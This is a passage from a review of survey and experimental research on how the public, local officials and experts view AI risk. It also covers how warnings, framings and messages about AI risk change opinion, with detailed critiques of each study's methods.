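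Much of the difference between the two polls probably comes from the middle answer. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, while Quinnipiac offered no such choice. The negative share is nearly the same in both polls, but the positive share is almost four times as large in Quinnipiac's, so people with mildly favourable views seem to choose the middle when they can. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac asked for a prediction, and someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still be nervous about it. A survey experiment that offered the middle answer to only half of the respondents could show how much of the difference it explains.

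Questions that ask people to agree or disagree with a statement can overstate support for it. Some respondents agree with almost anything, out of politeness or because they have never thought about the subject and the statement sounds reasonable. Suppose 60% of people favour a new safety rule, 20% oppose it and 20% have no opinion. If three-quarters of those with no opinion agree anyway, the pollster will report 75% support.

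The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters. Between 82% and 86% agreed with each of three statements: that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, that Congress should address the risk of losing control, and that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Support ranged from 59% to 78% on eight questions about federal oversight, which asked people either to choose between two approaches or to say whether they supported a proposal.

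The lower figures are consistent with agree-or-disagree questions inflating support. But the institute changed the subject as well as the format, and an off switch may be more popular than federal testing. An off switch is hard to object to in principle, especially when respondents aren't told how it would work or what its downsides would be. Quinnipiac's question on safety standards included a downside, and 86% still supported requiring companies to meet independent standards "even if it slows down AI development". So the public does support regulation, even if some polls exaggerate how much.

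The institute's poll is most useful for showing how much support for a ban depends on the alternative.

| Proposed ban | Alternative offered | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
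| Local data centres | Data centres with AI rules | 38% | 47% |

A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters prefer a ban, and a lobbyist that 21% do, because support depends on the alternatives offered. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of AI development, 47% chose slowing it down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. Anyone who quotes a poll on a pause or a ban should therefore state the other options.

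Poll results also depend on how pollsters find respondents. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels, which people join by signing up online. Roser excluded such polls because they can be badly wrong. One opt-in poll suggested that a fifth of young American adults thought the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample the same question.

This is a reason to doubt the institute's finding that concern about AI rose steeply with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. Pew's survey, taken the same month, found only a small difference between the youngest and oldest adults (55% and 59%), and the AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The questions and age groups differ, but Pew's random sample is the better guide to what young people think.

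The institute also calls the differences between the parties negligible, since 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted an off switch. When nearly everyone agrees with a statement, the parties can't differ much. They differ much more on how urgent the problem is. About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a September poll for *The Economist*, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A message about keeping AI under human control could therefore appeal to both parties, but Democrats will be more likely than Republicans to agree with one that treats AI as an emergency.

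### Local officials and seven countries

Politicians are harder to survey than the public, but *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who thought that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

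The officials also became more pessimistic about AI's effect over the rest of the century. In 2022, 37% expected its overall effect until 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. By 2023, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. ChatGPT's release between the surveys is the obvious explanation, though Hatz and colleagues can't rule out others.

The harms that officials most often expected between 2025 and 2050 resembled existing ones. In the two surveys combined, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. Stricter data privacy rules were the most popular policy, with 80% in favour. Officials in both parties expected similar effects but wanted different policies, which suggests that convincing Republicans of a danger won't necessarily win their support for the policies that Democrats favour.

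Only 30% of the officials felt informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 52% did not. Risk communication had therefore failed with most of them by the National Academies' definition of success. It may have improved since the later survey, which is now more than three years old.

There is less evidence from outside the United States, but it points to similar worries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 37 countries that found both concern and excitement about AI, along with pessimism about jobs and inequality.

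*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment on what people want from AI regulation, with 14,239 respondents in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. It used a conjoint design, in which each respondent chooses between two invented proposals whose features vary. One proposal might put safety first and leave enforcement to national governments, while the other puts innovation first and lets technology firms regulate themselves under international rules. From thousands of these choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature affects a proposal's chance of being chosen. This design avoids the problem with agree-or-disagree questions because respondents must reject one proposal.

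People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those that put innovation first, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps between government and company control and between international and national rules were only about a quarter as large, with people preferring government control and international rules. These percentages are not comparable with ordinary poll results because each proposal also had other features that people liked or disliked. But they suggest that many people who agree with a statement about safety will give up some safety for something else they want.

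The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weakest in India and China, where it was small enough in China to be due to chance. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies to regulation by government, while people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Respondents in five of the countries favoured international rules. In the other two, which are the leading AI powers, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. This is bad news for campaigners who want a treaty between the United States and China, although Americans were not opposed to international rules.

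People who thought AI risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally, put more weight on safety. Being on the left or the right made no difference. Respondents with high incomes, university degrees and professional jobs put less weight on safety, which matches the greater optimism of Pew's experts. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current regulation is very different from what citizens want, especially in the United States. That is a fair description of preferences, but governments can safely ignore a preference if few people vote on it, and the experiment did not measure how strongly people held theirs.

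### Four gaps between experts and the public

Polls show that experts and the public differ in their optimism about AI, knowledge of what it can do, expectations about timing, and trust. A message that narrows one of these gaps may not affect the others.

Pew's surveys show a large gap in optimism, but the public does see benefits in AI. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, followed by dependence on AI for thinking, at 56%. A company that advertises medical breakthroughs to calm the public will tell many people about a benefit they already hope for, without addressing their fear of job loss.

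The deficit model would predict a gap in knowledge between experts and the public. The best recent test of this is *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. This doesn't prove that the public is well informed, because the survey compared opinions and did not measure knowledge. But it is hard to blame the disagreement about AI's future on ignorance of its present abilities.

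Experience of using AI differs more. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Some of this gap must be due to their jobs, since AI is far better at writing software than at doing physical repairs.

Anthropic's staff and the public differ most on timing. Among staff, 91% expected that by 2030 AI would be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize, compared with 39% of adults. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers did. Answers about work again depend partly on what work people do, but the Nobel question is the same for everyone. Anthropic's employees may see progress sooner than outsiders do, but they also have reasons to believe in their employer's product, so they are not neutral judges of how fast it will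 improve.

Sacher and colleagues used an economic model to estimate the growth implied by each person's answers. The median estimate for American economic growth in 2030 was 17.1% among employees and 5.4% among adults, which is still about twice the normal rate. Ordinary Americans thus also expect large effects from AI, but smaller and later ones than the employees do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

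This complicates Pew's finding that experts worry less than the public about jobs. If Anthropic's staff follow the same reasoning and expect AI to do far more of their work, they should expect more unemployment than the public does. Pew surveyed conference speakers in 2024, while the Anthropic group are employees of a leading AI company in 2026, so a communicator who writes that "experts" are calm or frightened about jobs should specify which experts.

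A warning about AI can fail because the audience thinks the danger is further off than the warning says, even when they accept everything else in it. Someone who expects AI to progress slowly may agree that a superhuman system would be dangerous and still leave the problem to later generations. Evidence about how quickly AI is improving would be more useful to them than another description of the danger.

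The public and experts have similar levels of trust in companies, but experts' trust varies with where they work. In Pew's paired surveys, 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among the experts, 60% of those at universities lacked confidence, compared with 39% of those who worked for a company.

An Anthropic survey found that 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. Anthropic is an AI company itself, so it has little reason to exaggerate this distrust. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 3% of Americans trusted the leaders of AI companies a lot, and 45% did not trust them at all.

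Americans' trust in governments to regulate AI differs by party, which makes governments a difficult substitute as messengers. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. Donald Trump was president at the time, so some of these answers may reflect opinions of him more than opinions of AI.

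A chief executive who warns that AI could kill everyone is speaking to an audience that mostly distrusts AI executives. Some listeners may dismiss the warning as an advertisement for a powerful product. Others may find it more believable because it seems to go against the speaker's interests. The polls can't show which reaction is more common, because Quinnipiac asked about AI's danger and about AI executives in separate questions.

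## Experiments and before-and-after studies of messages about AI risk

Survey experiments can show whether a warning about AI changes people's minds, which polls cannot. The largest set of such experiments on AI risk tested the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from immediate harms. If the hypothesis is true, every successful campaign about extinction leaves the people AI is already harming worse off.

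### The argument that extinction is a distraction

Critics have mostly made this argument in interviews, blog posts and editorials, including the *Nature* editorial that Price attacked. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restated it as a chain of premises so they could check each one. In their version, talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment to AI. It also lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI systems nobody has built yet. The argument's conclusion is that all of this distracts from the harm AI does today.

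Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of these claims. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise, and probably explains the new fear of extinction too. Executives have a lot of influence over policy, but in the tobacco and energy industries they used it to play risks down. In 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

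Nick Clegg's comments also pose a problem for the claim that AI companies profit from fear of extinction. As president of global affairs at Meta, he said that AI's current problems deserve our full attention, and was sceptical of speculative predictions about future systems. His position is very close to the distraction argument, even though that argument is used to accuse companies like Meta. However, companies may differ in which fears benefit them.

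In their rebuttal, Swoboda and colleagues show that politicians and companies still pay attention to immediate harms, but not how much attention they would have paid if nobody had mentioned extinction. California might have passed more laws on current harms if its legislators had not also been working on the bill that Newsom vetoed. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make developers clean up their training data, which could do nothing to prevent a loss of control. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so a test by researchers who do not campaign on existential risk is especially useful.

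### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, provided the missing comparison, at least for ordinary readers. Between February and June 2024, they ran three survey experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons in total. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short lead text. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

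In Study 1, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question could mix up probability with severity, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three questions.

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses before collecting any data. Even if the headlines had no effect, 69 tests at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false positives on average, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. The table shows how much the existential risk headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. Asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after the adjustment.

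| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk a little more seriously. The other three rows suggest that the headlines did not also distract people, since five of the six figures are rises and distraction should have produced falls. In Study 1, people who read headlines about extinction even became more likely to think AI could cause immediate harms. Perhaps bad news about one danger makes people think worse of AI in general.

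The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which is the best evidence for distraction in the paper. Its adjusted P value was 0.051, close enough to the conventional limit of 0.05 to deserve attention. However, participants in the same study rated immediate harms as more likely, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, although that rise could easily be due to chance. The larger Study 3 found no fall in perceived impact. It was not an exact repeat, because all its participants were American and they rated every statement instead of one from each category. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a large distraction effect is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

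In Study 3, participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms but about equal in impact. Few people can believe that a catastrophe on that scale would be no worse than biased software, so participants may have given a similar score to anything that sounded serious. But Price's "big bang, low bar" argument works only on an audience that notices how much worse extinction would be, and communicators who rely on it evidently can't assume that their audience will.

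Rating scales are also a lenient test of distraction, because someone can rate both extinction and fraud nine out of ten but has limited time to campaign against them. A stricter experiment would make participants choose, for instance by dividing $100 between two charities after reading the headlines. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in their first two studies, but their main results come from the ratings.

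The experiments also tested only individuals, so they don't show how warnings about extinction affect research funding or political agendas. This is a serious limitation because many critics were complaining about institutions. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, for example, described the talk of extinction as a diversion used by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi have made it hard to argue that readers stop caring about bias once they hear about extinction, but this finding may not carry over to institutions, because a person can worry about both risks at once, while a foundation has to divide a limited budget between them. To test for effects on institutions, researchers would have to track budgets and parliamentary time, and estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

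### Good and bad news about the environment

The headlines about existential risk moved opinion by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Messages on a narrower subject can move it much more. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a short text about AI and the environment. The positive text described how AI can save energy in buildings, and the negative one described how much electricity AI consumes. Half the readers of each text were told it came from a scientist, and half were told it came from a journalist.

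When asked whether AI would affect the environment badly or well, on a scale from −100 to 100, the control group answered 8.5 on average. The table shows by how many points the two messages changed this and other answers. Asterisks mark changes that were significant in the researchers' main analysis.

| Outcome | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect of AI on the environment | +20.5* | −29.4* |
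| Expected effect of AI on humanity | +1.8 | −10.5* |
| Support for environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4* |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4* | −6.3* |
| Intention to use AI in future | −0.6 | −9.3* |

The negative message lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 29 points but raised support for regulation by only five, so the change in beliefs was a poor guide to the change in policy support. Even the five-point rise is uncertain, because Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test. That is legitimate when researchers predict the direction beforehand, but a standard two-sided test would have put the result just short of significance.

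The positive message changed support for subsidies far more than support for regulation. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this is because the message praised AI for saving energy in buildings, and the subsidy was for equipment that does the same. Campaigners who want support for a particular law should probably describe the danger it addresses, rather than make people gloomy about AI in general.

Readers of the negative message also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, which the message had not mentioned. The positive message had no matching effect. This may be because negative messages influence opinions on a wider range of topics, but the two texts also differed in scope. The positive one concentrated on buildings, while the negative one was about AI technologies in general.

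All four versions made people feel less informed about AI and the environment, by about four or five points on a 100-point scale. The National Academies' definition of success includes feeling adequately informed, so every version did badly by that measure. The drop might still be healthy, because people who had heard only that AI wastes electricity, or only that it saves electricity, may have learned that there was another side.

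Brodeur and colleagues found that it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. The two messengers' effects differed clearly on only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges. Other messengers may still make a difference, since the study did not test anyone as widely distrusted as the head of an AI company.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment in a nationally representative survey, compared a text that presented AI as social progress with one that presented it as a Pandora's box. People who read the text about progress were more supportive of AI. Some participants also saw images of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. The images alone did not change opinion, but they altered the effect of the text they accompanied.

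### Fear and hope

The most direct experiment on how frightening to be when writing about extinction is an Oxford master's dissertation by Johanna, who posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the dangers, another emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

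The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% called the existential risk from AI "extremely high", the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to call the risk "extremely low". The mixed article came next and the hopeful one last. The frightening article might have raised perceived risk even more if readers had not found it less credible.

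The results were different when Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. All three articles increased support compared with the control group. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences among the three were small enough to be due to chance. According to an automated summary posted under the results, however, a hopeful appeal creates greater support for regulation, and a hurried campaigner could easily have taken that as the finding.

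The frightening article was the most effective at increasing support for a six-month pause in AI development. Support was higher among people who reported feeling afraid and lower among those who felt hopeful. This makes sense because someone who has just read that researchers are making good progress on safety has less reason to want a pause. Both the frightening and hopeful articles made people slightly more likely to say they would read about the risks or discuss them.

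Johanna concludes that fear drives support for a pause, and that support for regulation may depend even more on convincing people that regulation would work. The evidence for these conclusions is weaker than the evidence for the articles' effects, because participants were randomly assigned an article but their feelings about it may have depended on their existing views. Someone who already wanted a pause, for example, may have been more easily frightened. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory also pointed out that there was only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. For instance, the hopeful article contained information about safety work that the frightening one left out. Johanna admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to interpret the results cautiously.

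### The wording and the warning

Some critics think the public overestimates AI because journalists describe it in human terms. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this by changing the wording of articles but not their content. They analysed answers from 815 Americans, most of whom read seven or eight pages about either large language models or the systems that recommend films and products. One version said nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

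Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues compared the changes in the two groups using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of ten in favour of an effect means the data are ten times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can also provide evidence that an effect is absent.

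The combined results for the two technologies favoured no difference between human-like and plain wording on every outcome except one, which was inconclusive. This weakens the case for correcting journalists who use human-like verbs, but it applies only to a single reading. Hou and colleagues note that small effects could add up over years of headlines about machines that think and decide, which their experiment could not detect.

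Explaining what AI does may work better than avoiding certain words. In research for the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), participants read one of several definitions of AI. The two best definitions helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data and made them less likely to describe it as sentient or conscious. But only 21% of participants said that their understanding of AI had changed.

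To check that reading could change anyone's views in one session, Hou and colleagues also gave another group extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI, and analysed the answers of 97 people. They cite earlier research by Palm and others as a reason to expect warnings to have an effect. The extracts lowered readers' opinion of AI's impact on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, and their confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37.

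The result for loss of control was inconclusive, which is surprising for a packet about catastrophe. With 97 people, the study may have been too small to detect an effect, or the articles may have given readers a bad impression of AI without persuading them of this particular danger. Campaigners who want the public to understand how people might lose control of AI should not assume that people who are alarmed about AI will understand this.

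The analysis of this packet compared people's answers before and after reading. Hou and colleagues asked about AI's impact on society in the same words both times, so the change in those answers is hard to attribute to the questions. But they asked different questions about safety testing before and after, always in the same order. If the later questions were harder to answer confidently, people would have appeared to lose faith in testing whatever they had read. This can't distort the comparison between human-like and plain wording, because both groups faced the same change of questions. Comparing these 97 people with those who read the neutral articles would have protected the result about safety testing in the same way.

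Readers of the warnings also used more human-like language when they later described a conversation with a chatbot. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but its Bayes factor was 2.7, which most researchers would call weak.

### Studies without a comparison group

The most dramatic figures about AI risk messages come from studies with no control group. In one of them, Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts. The texts listed experts who are worried, explained how an AI system might pursue its goals too literally, compared superintelligence to something more familiar, or told a story about a gradual loss of control. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

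Wilson did not ask participants for their opinions before they read the text. They had to report afterward how it had changed their minds, which people are not very good at judging, and the wording of the question made it fairly clear which answer the researcher hoped for. Psychologists call the resulting bias a demand effect. Polite answers were even more likely from the 20 participants who were Wilson's friends and family. Wilson thanks them for putting up with months of talk about AI risk, so they knew which answer would please. The other 80 were strangers recruited online, but they could probably guess too. A control group that read about something unrelated and answered the same questions would have shown how many people say they are more concerned whatever they read.

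Wilson describes the finding that such texts can change people's views as definitive, citing a statistic called Cohen's f. But Cohen's f measures how much the four texts differed from one another in their effects. It would have been zero if all four had greatly alarmed readers to the same degree. The story about losing control scored highest for both concern and regulation, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance, so campaigners should treat that result only as something to test in a larger study.

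The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis of 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands, split into ten surveys of 50. Participants answered questions before and after reading an article or watching a video about AI risk, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears or an interview with Elon Musk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

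The organisation also asked people to list the events most likely to cause human extinction, and counted its material as effective for anyone who ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. By this measure, awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, and in 64% for the most successful item. However, the measure cannot record a negative effect. Suppose a video does nothing, and people unsure of their ranking change it at random. If 15 out of 50 move AI up and 15 move it down, the organisation would report that awareness rose in 30% of viewers. The rise in the average estimate is more reliable because people who lowered their estimates pull the average down.

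Asking for a list is also a poor test of salience when the question is repeated within minutes. According to the organisation, more than 90% of people do not mention AI when it asks them for three possible causes of extinction. Anyone who has just watched a video about AI destroying humanity will think of AI when asked again, even if it has not become one of their concerns. Asking a month later would be a much better test.

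A reader of the summary objected that a campaign's success should not depend on how many people it terrified. The organisation replied that people can handle their emotions and have a right to know. Both may be right, but the study did not measure whether participants understood the danger better or merely feared it more.

The Harvard book talk of March 2026 had a more obvious problem of self-selection. The event promoted a book whose title states its argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its co-author Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, but only 89 answered the questions both before and after the event. Before the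 event, 93% of those 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

The rise in the median estimate from 50% to 70% makes the effect look larger than it was. Participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move in jumps. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants did not change their answer. Those who did were mostly the people who knew least about the subject.

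| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers seem to have raised their estimates because they heard arguments that were new to them, which the well-informed had taken into account years ago. Politeness is a less likely explanation, because the well-informed should then have raised their estimates too. The groups are tiny, though, and the fall among experts comes from two people. The newcomers had also chosen to spend an evening hearing about the end of humanity, so they may have been unusually open to persuasion.

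Experts' views were also hard to change in a larger study. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academic researchers. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then read a short passage and rated the statements again. Field's study did have a control condition, with participants randomly assigned to read either one of three warnings or a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk.

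Concern rose slightly after the readings in Field's study, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the emotional warning produced much the same reactions as the article from *WIRED*. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the study could have detected only a large effect. In Wilson's pilot, by contrast, most readers said they had changed their minds. Some of Field's experts were plainly annoyed by what they read. One complained about "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to predictions that simply extend a line on a graph.

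Field also found that 63% of the experts knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to avoid being switched off. Those who knew the idea well were somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Field infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. This is the deficit model again, applied to AI researchers instead of the public. Field could be right, but the correlation was weak, and people who already worry about catastrophe are also more likely to read about it. The failure of the readings doesn't settle the matter either, because a passage that takes less than five minutes to read can teach only a little. Researchers could test Field's explanation properly by teaching the main ideas of AI safety to a random half of a group of sceptical engineers.

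### Nobody has measured how long the effects last

These studies of warnings about AI risk do not report contacting participants again weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory says that about half of such an effect tended to persist in earlier research, but it did not check this for its own articles and videos. Experiments on other subjects suggest that less than half may persist.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a much steeper decline. The effect of talking to an AI system fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 at follow-up, and the effect of talking to a human persuader fell from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

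If the effects of the messages in the Existential Risk Observatory's study faded at similar rates, the 6.8-point rise in people's estimates of the chance of extinction would shrink to between one and three points. This is only a rough guide, because a warning about extinction may be more memorable than an argument about taxes, or people may put it out of their minds sooner because it is unpleasant and there is little they can do about it. The conversations were also a more powerful form of persuasion than most of the messages about AI risk. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that talking to a chatbot was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message it had written.

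A second survey a month later would not be hard to arrange, since most of these studies recruited people through online platforms that can contact them again. Imitating the way people usually hear about AI would be harder. A real campaign may reach the same person many times, through the news, podcasts and worried colleagues, and each reminder may restore some of the effect that has faded. But that person will also hear from people who think AI risk is nonsense, which hardly anyone in these experiments did.

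## Message rankings and focus groups

The experiments on AI warnings compared only a few texts at a time. Campaigners choosing among many drafts often use message rankings or focus groups instead. The organisations that run them often want to influence public opinion or the law, so knowing who ran each one is useful.

### Eighteen messages on six themes

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues ranked 18 warnings about AI to find out which would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes responsible AI. The other two work for the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Their paper names no outside funder. All four want the public to demand laws that would reduce existential risk, but they had already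 argued on psychological grounds that existential risk is a poor theme for a campaign.

The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 American adults answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Across all 15,945 questions, each message appeared about 3,500 times, or roughly three times per respondent.

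This is a MaxDiff survey, and three invented messages show how the scores work out at this size.

| Message | Times shown | "Most" picks | "Least" picks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,543 | 1,310 | 530 | +0.22 |
| B | 3,543 | 890 | 880 | 0.00 |
| C | 3,543 | 560 | 1,270 | −0.20 |

If everyone picked at random, each message would get about 886 "most" picks and 886 "least" picks, and score close to zero. The average score of all 18 messages is always about zero because every question adds one pick of each kind. Message B's score could mean that people had no strong feelings about it, or that some loved it and others hated it.

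In the real ranking, messages about jobs came first and messages about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk last.

The three messages about children did about equally well. The mental health average depended heavily on one message, in which someone says that AI "was a good therapist" until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the average would have been zero rather than negative. Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme, so better-written messages might move a theme up a place or two. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that they tested few messages but conclude that theme matters more than style. Within the jobs and children themes, plain statements of the risk did better than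 stories or appeals to what other people think.

### Which audiences preferred which themes

The paper's summary slightly overstates the result when it calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics". Existential risk ranked worst or second-worst in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

| Group | What stood out |
|---|---|
| Ages 18–24 | Existential risk came fourth |
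| Ages 25–34 | Strong response to inequality |
| Ages 35–44 | More interest in mental health |
| Ages 65 and over, with adult children | Strongest response to children and jobs |
| Women | Stronger response to children than men |
| People without children | Children came second |
| Trump voters and the oldest respondents | Stronger response to weapons of mass destruction |

Each group's scores also average about zero, so older people's high scores for messages about children mean that they often chose those messages over the other 15, not that they were more alarmed about children than younger people were. A group frightened by everything and a group bored by everything could have identical scores. The age groups are also small, with an average of about 177 people each if there were six groups, so the fourth place of existential risk among the youngest is too weak a basis for a youth strategy.

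Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend two audiences from an earlier survey by their own organisation, Seismic Foundation. That survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), covered more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves on 15 sliding scales, each between two opposite statements about AI or the world. Analysts used principal component analysis to merge questions that people tended to answer alike into broader scales, then used a statistical model to sort people with similar positions into 20 groups. Seismic picked out five groups whose members worried more about AI, or thought their jobs were more exposed to it, and were also more likely to take civic action.

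One of the two recommended groups is the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries. They are well educated, use AI a lot and go to protests much more often than average. They are twice as likely as other respondents to think that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. The other group is the "World Guardians", about 31 million people. They tend to be richer, somewhat older and socially progressive, and they vote and sign petitions. They feel fairly secure in their own jobs but worry about future generations, and 60% think AI is regulated too little.

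A campaign with a small budget would benefit from starting with people who already sign petitions. But the message ranking used a separate sample, and Trippenbach and colleagues do not report sorting it into the same groups, so they have not shown which messages the Tech-Positive Urbanites or the World Guardians prefer. The Tech-Positive Urbanites would probably respond to messages about jobs. The World Guardians might not, since they feel their own jobs are safe and 57% of them worry about AI making decisions in war. A message about catastrophe could suit them better than the average American.

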